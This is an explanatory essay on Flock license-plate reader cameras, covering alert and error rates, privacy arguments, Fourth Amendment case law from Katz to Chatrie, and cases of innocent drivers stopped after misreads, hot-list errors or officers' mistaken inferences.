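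Some towns have published figures showing how often a plate reading leads to an alert. Skokie, Illinois, counted 21,029,664 readings and about 136,427 alerts, according to an agenda item quoted in MuckRock's *Flock Contract Renewal Skokie Illinois*, a public-records request. That is about one alert for every 154 readings.

Nearby Oak Park had eight cameras, six of them within two blocks of the Chicago border. Wednesday Journal's *With immigration concerns, Flock's future in Oak Park debated* (2025) reported that the cameras recorded more than 400,000 vehicles in 30 days in the summer of 2025, and that police had received nearly 30,000 alerts during 2024. If traffic was similar in both years, about 0.6 percent of readings produced an alert. Most alerts were for suspected stolen plates, while 1,728 were for suspected stolen vehicles, roughly one for every 2,800 readings.

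Alerts also can't be counted as arrests, because one car can set off several as it passes different cameras, and some alerts are wrong. In Oak Park, the results did not persuade the police oversight committee. *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024), written on the committee's behalf, explained why a majority wanted to cancel the contract after 21 months. Flock Safety's page for the village, *Oak Park IL PD*, later listed no cameras.

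In both suburbs, more than 99 percent of the records described cars that were on no list, and police need those records only for retrospective searches. The system therefore collects many other records for each useful one. The low share of hits does not mean that the cameras fail, since few cars on any road are stolen.

### Is the cost to privacy small?

Donovan argues that the cameras can leave drivers with more privacy. Without them, an officer looking for a suspect's car may stop every car of the same color, checking names and licenses while the suspect drives away. With a plate number, the officer doesn't need to stop those other drivers. This is the defenders' best point about privacy, and Lehman makes a similar one when he says that cameras can make policing fairer. Researchers could test Donovan's claim by counting stops before and after a city installs cameras. The evidence that defenders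 cite is about crime and arrests, not the number of stops, and wrong alerts from the cameras also cause some stops.

Lehman treats the harm mainly as misuse by officers, which better rules might reduce. Reason Foundation describes a case in which the harm came from ordinary police work. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to find Edward Abrams-Phillips, who had an outstanding warrant. The search also showed repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. The deputies cited those lawful trips and a claimed smell of marijuana to justify searching the car. An audit log would have shown nothing improper, because the system is meant to find wanted people. Lehman's proposed rules would not have kept the deputies from seeing Abrams-Phillips's travel history.

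### A camera at the front door

In his best-known reply, Fox asks what Lehman would think of a high-resolution police camera on a pole, pointed at Lehman's front door. Fox says Lehman should, by his own logic, be "elated," because the camera would deter burglars and record any who came. But it would also let officials note when packages arrive, when Lehman walks the dog and when his children leave for school.

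Lehman can consistently support plate readers and refuse the door camera in Fox's example if he weighs each camera's benefits against its intrusion on privacy. The door camera would watch one family all day and prevent very few burglaries, since it guards only one house. A plate reader photographs a passing car for an instant and helps protect everyone nearby. Fox's example refutes only the view that any reduction in crime justifies any surveillance, which Lehman does not hold.

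The example is plausible, though. Fox links it to a brief that Cato filed in *Williamson v. United States*. In October 2018, officers secretly put two cameras on utility poles outside Rolando Williamson's home, and one could see over the eight-foot fence around most of the backyard. They watched for more than ten months without a warrant, according to the Cato Institute's *Williamson v. United States*. The footage helped convict Williamson, and a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the police had searched unlawfully.

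Other courts have allowed similar evidence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes one case in which police recorded the front of a drug suspect's home for 18 months and another in which they recorded a home for eight months. The Cato Institute's *Moore v. United States* explains that the judges in the eight-month case split evenly on whether the recording was constitutional.

The Williamson brief supports Fox's intuition about the home more than his conclusion about the road. In *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, Cavedon, Skorup and Bondank (2025) set out the question in the case, which is whether a "purposeful, investigative act" by police directed at someone's home and the area immediately around it is a search. A plate reader on a highway is not directed at a particular person or at a house. A road is also more open than Williamson's yards, which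 the government argued were themselves open to public view. Sauer, Duva and Booth (2026) point out in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that the lower courts had agreed with that argument.

For one family in Arkansas, a plate reader did much of what Fox imagines. The Institute for Justice (2025) says it stood directly in front of their home and photographed the driveway and part of the front yard whenever a vehicle went by, as well as the family each time they left or came back. The city moved the camera after the institute stepped in.

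A network of readers can also show where people go after they leave home, which a camera at the door cannot. Here Fox's example does pose a problem for Lehman's position. Lehman has said he is "skeptical" that collecting images of public conduct amounts to a search, but a front door is often visible from a public street too. If he objects to months of recording there, he needs a reason that would not also apply to months of records from the road. He could appeal to the special protection of the home or to the number of cameras. He has also said he can imagine a threshold at which police should need a warrant, but he has not said where it lies.

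### Confining everyone

Fox also replies that a free society has to tolerate some crime, because the state could prevent all crime only by confining everyone in advance.

Lehman would agree, since he claims only a probable and moderate benefit. Almost any good policy becomes absurd if a government pursues it without limit, including the reliable arrests that Fox himself favors. A city can try to reduce car thefts by five or ten percent without committing itself to locking up its residents, just as it can lower a speed limit without committing itself to banning cars.

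The argument does apply to Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley. He predicted in a 2024 podcast interview that Flock's products would end crime in the United States within ten years, according to Wednesday Journal. Anyone who seriously wanted to end crime would have no obvious reason to limit surveillance to license plates.

A more modest version of Fox's point also counts against moderate defenders. A council might approve 20 plate readers for a small reduction in theft, then video cameras, then software that links them, and find each purchase reasonable without ever voting on the whole system. Lehman's proposed limits on storage and access are an attempt to set a stopping point, but it is unclear whether they would hold when a new product offers another small gain.

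### What a weighing would need

Donovan puts the cost of a Flock camera at $3,000 a year, so the 23 cameras that a typical agency in the study had after a year would cost about $69,000 annually. If they cut car thefts by 5.2 percent in a city that has 1,000 a year, the city would pay about $1,300 for each theft avoided, before counting officers' time. That is a good price, but a town with 100 thefts a year and as many cameras would pay ten times as much for each theft avoided.

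The figure would still have to be compared with the results of spending the same money on ordinary cameras or detectives. It would also matter whether thieves stopped stealing or moved to the next town. *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, by Lum, Koper and colleagues, considers public confidence as well as public safety. Flock's rapid spread has reduced public confidence in the police, whatever its effect on car owners.

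Live alerts and searches of stored records also need to be assessed separately, because a fall in car theft could come largely from alerts, which work without stored records. The benefits of the stored records are much harder to measure. Lehman has compiled a database of cases that plate readers helped to solve, and the Providence case shows how valuable one search can be. But a list of successes doesn't show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway, or how many searches didn't help. The best available evidence is therefore least informative about the stored records, which are the part of the system that people object to most.

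Mourtgos and Adams measured a benefit but do not claim to settle whether it justifies the cameras. They leave communities to weigh it against the loss of privacy, which there is no agreed way to measure.

Fox sometimes writes as if he too were weighing liberty against safety. He mentions a trade-off and a baseline of risk, and quotes Benjamin Franklin's warning against giving up "essential liberty" for "a little temporary safety." That warning does not cover giving up a minor liberty, or accepting a loss of liberty for a large and lasting gain in safety. But Fox never estimates how much safety the cameras provide, or says how much they would have to provide to change his mind. His main claim is that liberty comes before efficient policing, and he adds that a company that depends on violating constitutional rights should not survive.

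Fox is arguing from a right, so the dispute over 11 percent or 5.2 percent is almost irrelevant to his case, and a better study would not refute it. But he also has to prove that drivers on a public road have a right against this kind of recording. His front-door example cannot prove that, because most people's outrage in that example comes from the location being a home.

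## When does recording cars on public roads become a search?

States require license plates so that other people can read them, and an officer on a street corner may write down any plate that goes by. Defenders of plate readers argue that a camera does the same work faster. Flock told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that its readers capture "point-in-time images of vehicles in public view" (*License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in location tracking*).

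Critics respond with the aggregation argument. They accept that each observation is lawful but argue that many together can amount to a search. One sighting of a car near a hospital reveals almost nothing, but thirty sightings there, always on weekday mornings, suggest a job or a course of treatment. People who saw the car on the street did not learn this. In the past, the police could have learned it only by having officers follow the driver, which was too expensive to do without a good reason. Critics therefore argue that drivers reasonably expect strangers to see them but do not expect anyone to keep a record of all the occasions. In their view, an officer who opens such a record intrudes on something private, even though everything in it happened in public.

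Advocacy groups extend the argument beyond one city's cameras. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), its summary of a brief in a Virginia case, the ACLU objects that plate-reader systems pool location points in interconnected databases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) adds that police can combine plate records with other data to infer who people are.

The weak point of this argument is that the text of the Fourth Amendment doesn't set a number of sightings that amounts to a search. If one sighting is not a search and 500 are, the threshold must be somewhere in between.

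### From a phone booth to a cell tower

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded a man placing bets. They never entered the booth, so the recording was not a search under the older trespass test. The Supreme Court ruled that it was a search, because someone who shuts the door of a phone booth can assume that nobody is recording the call. The reasonable-expectation test comes from this case. Both sides in the Flock dispute can cite *Katz*, since the justices also said that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public.

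*United States v. Knotts* (1983) is the best precedent for defenders of the cameras. Police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used it to follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court found no search, because anyone could have watched the car on the road. When the defendant warned that such a ruling would let police track any citizen around the clock, the Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology made that possible.

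In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority relied on the trespass of attaching the device, so its reasoning doesn't help a driver photographed by a camera on a pole. But five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking a car for so long violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. This was the first real support for the aggregation argument at the Supreme Court.

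The Supreme Court made this idea law in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of store robberies had obtained the phone records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from wireless carriers without a warrant. The records showed the time and his phone's rough location whenever it connected to a cell tower, an average of 101 entries a day. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of such records. It stressed that the records were detailed, covered everyone, and let police reconstruct a person's movements from before he became a suspect. Plate readers also record everyone who drives past and store the records for police to check later, but those records are far less detailed. The Court added that it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras, and defenders of plate readers say they belong in that category.

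In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, applied *Carpenter* to cameras in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. Baltimore had hired a company to fly planes over the city and photograph most of it about once a second. The planes flew only in daylight, and people appeared as dots too blurred to recognize. A narrow majority still ruled that police use of the images would be a search. It reasoned that police could identify a dot from the house it left in the morning and fill the gaps with other tools, including plate readers. The decision helps Flock's critics because it shows that an incomplete record can still be too revealing. But the planes recorded nearly a whole city continuously for hours, while a plate reader records one stretch of road.

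### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

On June 29 the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. With no suspect, police got a geofence warrant, which required Google to turn over data on every phone within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters. The police started with 19 anonymous users, looked at two hours of movements for nine of them, and then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

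Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan wrote that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. The Fourth Amendment also has no exception for small searches, since an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. And a two-hour limit does little to restrict police power when officers can choose any two hours from a database that covers everything. Kagan compared that power to a "virtual panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

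The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Flock points out in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that the Court did not discuss plate readers.

Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice told The Record that the justices had considered everything in the database, not only what police opened. If courts treat Flock the same way, police could not defend themselves by pointing out that an officer viewed only three sightings, because the system could have produced hundreds.

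But Kagan set *Knotts* aside partly because the beeper had stayed on public roads, while a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Flock relies on that passage because plate readers also stay on public roads. Kagan also described Location History as the user's own, like a personal journal, and drivers don't use Flock's records to recall where they have been. Drivers might also lose the vote of Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth to side with Chatrie, and need all of the other five. Gorsuch wants to replace the *Katz* test with one based on property, and a plate reading on a company's server is not obviously the driver's property.

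Soyfer's reading is plausible, but the Court would have to go a step further to adopt it. The panopticon Kagan described covered movements "in both public and private places," while plate readers record only the public ones. But the five justices who worried about long-term tracking in *Jones* were discussing a car on public roads.

### A driver recorded 526 times

The Fourth Circuit may be the first federal appeals court to settle this question, in a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia. Two area residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city with the help of the Institute for Justice. Norfolk had 176 Flock cameras, according to their court filing, which Courthouse News quoted. The cameras recorded one plaintiff 526 times from mid-February to early July 2025.

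Over those roughly 137 days, the cameras recorded the car a little under four times a day. Carpenter's phone produced about 26 times as many entries per day, and Google's Location History, which averaged 720 a day, produced nearly 190 times as many.

How much police could learn depends at least as much on the number of different cameras, and what stands near them, as on the number of sightings. A driver who passed two cameras on the way to work and two on the way home every day would be recorded 548 times in the same period, and most of those sightings would only confirm the commute. If the 526 sightings came from a hundred different cameras, police could learn much more about where the driver shops, worships and spends the evening.

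A plate reader doesn't record what a driver did between two photographs, or who was driving unless a photograph shows it, so police would have to infer these things. If a car passed a camera near a clinic at 9:05 and passed it going the other way at 10:10, the driver may have had an appointment or visited a friend on the same street. Repeated trips would make one explanation more likely.

The lawsuit's total also covers a longer period than an officer could usually search. A search on any given day would have returned about 115 of these sightings under Flock's old 30-day retention default, and about 27 under the new seven-day default.

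In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city on January 27, 2026, without a trial. His opinion addresses whether the plaintiffs could sue and whether the city's use of the cameras was constitutional. Davis concluded that the cameras did not capture the whole of a driver's movements because they recorded only fixed points on public roads and did not follow anyone constantly (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*). In its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the Policing Project notes that Davis was trying to apply the Baltimore decision, but argues that he gave too little weight to the network's reach and its links to other surveillance systems.

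Flock called the ruling "a clear and definitive legal win" in *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026). The win was clear but hardly definitive, because Davis warned that the outcome could change as cameras spread, and ruled five months before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*.

Schmidt and Arrington appealed, and Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13. The appeal was still undecided in early October. A published decision would bind federal trial judges in five states. The judges hearing the appeal must follow the Baltimore case, so the plaintiffs probably have a better chance than they would in most other circuits.

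### Three results in one week

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, began following a rental car only because it had California plates, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026). Alaniz searched Flock's database for the car's history and typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons. Smalley writes that Alaniz had by then seen the car change lanes without signaling, but Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (2026) reports that he had not yet seen any violation.

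Flock returned more than 50 sightings of the car from one month. They showed it traveling from Missouri through Oklahoma toward the Arizona-California border and back, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, asked about these travels and searched the car, which contained 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

On October 1 Judge Sara Hill ruled that the database search had violated the Fourth Amendment and barred prosecutors from using the drugs as evidence. Hill accepted that plate readers give a rougher picture than phones do, but found their use unconstitutional in this case because police could passively catalog people's whereabouts over an extended period and then use the catalog for any purpose. Hill called this "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice."

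Hill answered the public-road argument by pointing out that phones also travel in plain view. But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect phone records partly because phones go indoors as well. An appeals court that wanted to reverse Hill would probably start with that difference between phones and cars.

The decision binds nobody outside the case. Other trial judges may find it persuasive, but even Hill's colleagues in the same courthouse are free to disagree. Flock told Smalley that several recent Oklahoma decisions had reached the opposite conclusion. By October 7 the authorities had not said whether they would appeal. If they did, the case would go to the Tenth Circuit, whose decision would bind federal courts in six states.

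One day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit over San Jose's plate readers, which Reason described as "much more typical of litigation in this area." The Electronic Frontier Foundation had argued that searching a plate database is like tracking a phone, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*. The plaintiffs had sued under the state constitution, so the dismissal did not resolve any Fourth Amendment question.

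In the third case, from Texas, a Bexar County deputy pulled Alek Schott over for drifting between lanes as he drove home to Houston from a work trip. Schott's dashboard camera showed that he hadn't, according to Bullock, the president of the Institute for Justice, which represented him. Bullock also says the case helped expose a Border Patrol program in which the agency used plate readers to look for suspicious travel patterns and then asked local police to stop the cars.

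On September 28 a federal jury in San Antonio found the county liable. The title of the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) overstates the result, because jurors decide facts and liability and do not strike down programs. Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, reported that the verdict centered on evidence that the traffic violation never occurred and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. A jury could reach that verdict without deciding whether police need a warrant to look up a car's travels, and the verdict sets no precedent on that question. It may still make other sheriffs more careful about the stops they order.

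In November Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argued that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. A month earlier Reason, which is critical of Flock, had found that state and federal courts "almost uniformly" saw no Fourth Amendment problem in searching the databases. Tokson gives more weight to where the law is heading, and Reason to how many cases each side has won. Few judges have yet had *Chatrie* to consider when ruling on plate readers, so the older rulings upholding these searches are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though they are still the precedents that most judges will find.

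State decisions also have limited reach. A state's highest court can bind that state's lower courts and can read the state constitution as more protective than the federal one, but its reading of the Fourth Amendment does not bind federal judges. In the best-known state ruling, *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts police had used four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow a suspected drug dealer. The state's highest court found no search, but said that enough cameras in enough places would produce one. In *State v. Simonson*, a Washington appeals court found the comparison between Flock photographs and phone or GPS tracking "uncompelling", according to Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*.

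### Why most judges have sided with the police

Courts that uphold the cameras can accept that a long record of someone's movements would be private and still say that plate readers don't produce one. A car may pass no camera for days, its owner may lend it to a relative, and the record stops when the driver parks and walks away. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who thinks *Chatrie* strengthens the case against warrantless plate-reader searches, concedes in The Record that license plates "are after all designed for identification."

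Flock contrasts its separate photographs with the phone record in *Carpenter*, which had 101 location points a day for 127 days. The daily figure is a fair contrast, but the 127 days are misleading. The Court's holding in *Carpenter* required only seven days of data, and Kagan corrected the dissenters in *Chatrie* for using the longer period.

Most criminal cases have involved few plate-camera records. A federal judge in Ohio, J. Philip Calabrese, compared several cases while ruling in a robbery prosecution, and the legal blog FourthAmendment.com reproduced his list in *N.D.Ohio: ALPR does not equate with CSLI*. One case involved two images, another three locations, and another about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks. The longest record of a single vehicle seems to be from *United States v. Bowers*, where police got 106 results from 33 locations over four and a half months. The *Bowers*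 judge also refused to exclude the evidence.

In *United States v. Sturdivant*, Judge Calabrese considered whether recording cars on public roads was a search and called it "a close and difficult constitutional question." The judge let prosecutors use the plate-reader evidence, but also saw "a qualitative leap forward" from most earlier cases and warned that such evidence was at risk if police did not get a warrant.

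Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, gives the strongest theoretical reason for caution. In a 2012 *Michigan Law Review* article, written before Flock existed, he urged courts to reject the aggregation argument, which scholars call the mosaic theory. Judges have traditionally asked whether each step the police took was a search. If no step was, the investigation as a whole was not one either. Under the mosaic theory, judges would consider the steps together, and Kerr thought this raised questions that courts could not answer consistently. They would have to decide how long police can watch someone before it becomes a search, which tools count, and whether to add one agency's observations to another's. If the first ten days of watching were lawful and the eleventh was not, they would also have to decide which evidence to exclude. Kerr preferred to let legislatures write such rules.

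The objection is strong because an officer needs to know the rule before starting a search. The deputy in Tulsa could not have known whether Flock would return two sightings or 50. If judges decide by counting the results afterward, they punish or excuse the officer for where someone else drove.

In *Chatrie*, Kagan raised the same concern against the government. If obtaining six hours of phone data didn't count as a search, Kagan asked, could police request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? The majority avoided the problem by treating any request for phone-location data as a search. That solution is harder to apply to plate readers. If every look at stored data were a search, an officer would be conducting a search by checking one photograph taken by one camera ten minutes ago, even though the officer could have stood there and read the plate.

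A warrant requirement could also prevent more useful searches than its supporters expect. Police who ask for one person's phone records usually know whom they are investigating, but in Providence they had only a car's description, so a warrant would have had to cover every matching car. *Chatrie* left open whether a warrant of that kind can be valid. Smalley reported that in August a federal judge in Mississippi ruled that warrants for every phone near a cell tower were unconstitutional general warrants. If other judges applied the same reasoning to searches by car description, police might be unable to get a warrant for the kind of search that solved the Providence case.

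### Density, length or the kind of search

Courts could decide whether recording cars is a search based on how densely the cameras are placed, how long a period the record covers, or what the officer uses the system to do. Their decisions so far do not correspond consistently to the amount of data.

| Record | Average sightings a day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Location History in *Chatrie* | 720 | Yes |
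| Cell-tower records in *Carpenter* | 101 | Yes |
| One plaintiff in Norfolk | About 3.8 | No, on appeal |
| Melisa Kyle's car in Oklahoma | About 1.7 | Yes |
| The car in *Bowers* | About 0.8 | No |

The phone cases are in a different range from all the others. Among the plate-reader cases, the Norfolk driver had more than twice as many sightings a day as Kyle but lost. Judge Hill reacted to the distance the record covered and the deputy's lack of a good reason to look at least as much as to the number of sightings.

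Camera density has the best support in earlier decisions. Davis in Norfolk and the Massachusetts court both expected the answer to change as cameras multiplied, which makes sense because more cameras leave fewer gaps in the record of a car's movements. But a rule based on density would go out of date with each new camera contract. It would also be unclear which cameras to count, since an officer in a town with ten cameras can search data from thousands elsewhere.

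The length of tracking is easier to measure, and Hill stressed that the police could follow Kyle over an extended period. If courts set the limit at a period of weeks, Flock's seven-day default might keep most searches lawful. At the same rate, a seven-day search for Kyle's car would have returned about 12 sightings. But *Chatrie* makes a time limit hard to defend, because Kagan refused to give police a period of free access to phone data.

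The most workable rule would depend on the kind of search, because officers know what they are asking for before they run it. A hot-list alert reveals nobody's past movements. The aggregation argument concerns searches of one plate's history, and a court could require a warrant for those whether the system returned three sightings or 300. No federal appeals court has adopted this rule, and judges would have to accept that looking up one old reading is different from seeing the car in person.

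It would also not resolve the example Clark Neily gave on Cato's podcast. An officer who asks which cars left a crime scene during a certain hour learns one location for each of many drivers, so there is little to aggregate. Yet this is the plate-reader search that most resembles the geofence in *Chatrie*. Calabrese's list includes a Virginia case, *United States v. Martin*, in which one Flock query returned the maximum of 2,500 results, presumably for many vehicles rather than one. The better objection is that such a search resembles a general warrant, even if police learn little about each driver.

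### Where Cato's writers stand

Matthew Cavedon is the closest to Hill, who required roughly the judicial approval that Cavedon wants for searches of stored records.

Patrick Eddington's objection to collecting the data at all has much less support in these cases. Hill excluded the results of one search but left Flock's cameras running. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* likewise concern police obtaining records, and leave the phone companies free to create them. A court could distinguish those two cases because the Norfolk police themselves set up the system that creates the records. The Norfolk plaintiffs do challenge the whole program, and the Cato Institute supports them in its brief. Cato Institute (2026) describes their claim as one against "sweeping, warrantless tracking", wording that is consistent with either banning the recording or requiring a warrant to search the records.

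Mike Fox draws the broadest conclusion from the Texas verdict. In *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* (2026), he calls it "an indictment of the modern mass surveillance dragnet" and praises the role of local jurors in disputes between citizens and their government. The jurors may well have disliked the surveillance, but they also had dashboard camera evidence that contradicted a deputy's story. A county can lose on that evidence even where plate readers are legal.

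## Mistaken stops: how a wrong alert reaches an innocent driver

Alek Schott's stop in Texas began with a deputy's claim about his driving, but police have stopped other innocent drivers because of an automatic alert. Mike Fox blames the software, writing that automated surveillance turns "minor computer glitches into life-threatening police encounters."

Police can stop an innocent driver because the software misread the plate, the hot list was wrong, or an officer drew the wrong conclusion from accurate records. People debating the cameras often treat these failures as one problem, but a better camera would prevent only the misreadings. Fox names three people harmed by automated errors, and a misread plate does not seem to be the cause in any of their cases.

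### When the camera misreads a plate

In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a 2, and police got an alert for a stolen vehicle. Officers held Upchurch at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The authorities dropped the charges, but Shahid writes in *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (2026) that Upchurch lost his job and his home. He settled with the arresting officer for $35,000.

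Software that misread a digit also led police in Sherwood, Arkansas, to stop a couple with a baby at gunpoint. Carscoops, a car news site, reports that the officer did not notice in time that the plates differed, and that police handcuffed both parents before clearing up the mistake. CBS News found that mistakes often combine machine and human error in this way.

### When the hot list is wrong

Police have repeatedly pulled over Kyle Dausman, of Cherry Hills Village, Colorado, because alerts link his truck to an arrest warrant. Fox says the cameras misread Dausman's plate, while the Institute for Justice says officers put the plate number on a hot list by mistake. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* reports that the police chief blamed a data-entry problem in another man's warrant, involving the letter O and a zero.

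Fox's post mentions the same confusion of O and zero, but as a mistake algorithms make. If the chief is right, the mistake was in the warrant record, so even a camera that read every plate correctly would have kept flagging Dausman. His local police worked out that he was not the wanted man, but alerts continued in other towns, according to Futurism's *Model Citizen*.

In the best-documented hot-list error, four police cars boxed in Joel Feder, a journalist for the car news site The Drive, outside a store in Plymouth, Minnesota, in June 2026. He was testing a Range Rover. Jaguar Land Rover had lost a plate, 34 03 DTM, at a photo shoot in Los Angeles and reported it to the police. The number went into the FBI's national database as 34 DTM, without the small 03 that New Jersey prints in the middle of manufacturers' plates. Feder's plate, 34 10 DTM, differed from the lost one only in those small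 digits.

In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, Feder (2026) writes that Plymouth police had been tracking him for days. An officer told him that police were also tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) describes how another car writer spent 90 minutes at a Nebraska roadside after a similar match.

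Feder first thought the camera had missed the small 10. A Flock spokesman quoted in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) replied that this made no difference, because the system flags any plate that contains the listed characters, even if it has others too. It does this because police sometimes have only part of a plate number. Flock therefore holds that its software worked correctly. The software did read the plate correctly, but it also includes the rule that counts a longer plate as a match, even if police asked for that rule.

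The officers who stopped Feder kept their hands on their guns. Officers drew their guns on Amber Newell, a Milwaukee driver, in August after a database error, and she lost two jobs because of the stop, according to FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026).

### When an officer draws the wrong conclusion

In September 2025 someone stole a package worth $25 or less from a porch in Bow Mar, a small Colorado town. No alert led police to Chrisanna Elser, but Flock records showed her green Rivian in the town between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. that day. Sergeant Jamie Milliman, who also had doorbell video of the thief, went to Elser's home with a summons and said the case was "a lock. One hundred percent." He told her she had driven through Bow Mar about 20 times in the past month, and refused to show her the video.

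The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Elser had been visiting her tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the porch. She spent days collecting her phone's location history, surveillance images from the tailor and video from her truck's cameras. More than two weeks after Milliman's visit, the police chief voided the summons and complimented Elser on her evidence ("nicely done btw").

Flock cameras correctly linked Elser's car to a town, and the sergeant then linked her to the porch. Fox wrongly attributes the second step to a camera, writing that it linked Elser to a home where she had never been. The Colorado Sun found that the chief later reprimanded Milliman for his rudeness but cited no error in his use of the footage. Elser has since sued the police and Flock, according to *Denver woman sues police, Flock Safety after being falsely accused of stealing* (Prentzel and Lenz, 2026).

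Clark Neily described this kind of search on Cato's podcast, and Milliman treated the car's appearance in the results as close to proof. Lindsey Isaacs spent 13 days in jail in Florida, also after a camera read the plate correctly.

Searching by appearance makes this mistake easier. San Diego police looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking had no plate number, so they relied on Flock's vehicle fingerprint. They arrested three people in a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away during the crime. The Institute for Justice reports that one of them spent nearly a month in jail.

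Fox makes clear that the third example involves facial recognition, not plate readers. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in jail after the software linked her to a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Hers was by far the worst outcome of the three. The case may show that police trust computer matches too readily, but it is not evidence about the accuracy of plate readers.

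### Counting wrong alerts and wrongful stops

Nobody keeps a national count of mistaken stops. In July 2026 the Institute for Justice reported at least 27 cases since 2018. It found them in news reports and court records and included only those involving fixed cameras. About a third came from machine error. In the rest, people had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at an innocent person. The institute's list has since grown to 37 entries, one of which is a city's record of wrong alerts rather than a stop.

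The survey probably misses most mistaken stops and exaggerates the share that involve guns, because reporters rarely hear about a stop that ends with an apology after five minutes. It found 27 cases in eight years, a tiny number for a network that scans 20 billion vehicles a month. Figures from Oak Park, Illinois, the only place the institute found that regularly publishes its errors, also suggest that many are missing. In a typical reporting period, police there released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops that Flock alerts prompted.

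Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024, and the department found that 1,011 of them, or 71 percent, were misreads. In one week, 16 of 17 flagged plates were wrong, according to records obtained by Business Insider and described in *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public-relations firm Red Banyan. Flock replied that Roseville used older cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. That may explain the high error rate, which may not hold in other cities. None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

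In Los Angeles, some alerts flagged cars that were not stolen even though the camera had matched the plate correctly. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) identified 161 such alerts in August and September 2025, compared with 337 that led police to a stolen car. One cause is delay in updating the hot lists.

Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* blamed Flock's cameras for the 161 false alerts, but the data came from patrol-car cameras made by Axon, a competitor, and those cameras had read the plates correctly. Biometric Update was more careful and treated outdated hot lists as a separate risk in the department's wider program. Red Banyan identified the cause correctly but reported that about one alert in three was false. That fraction compares the 161 false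 alerts only with the 337 recoveries and omits more than 4,500 alerts for which officers recorded no action, so the true rate is unknown.

### Flock's accuracy figures

Flock has at various times claimed accuracy rates from 93 to 99 percent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The Institute for Justice calculates that even 93 percent accuracy would mean well over a billion wrong readings a month. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of those errors are harmless to drivers, because a misread plate triggers an alert only if the wrong number is on a hot list.

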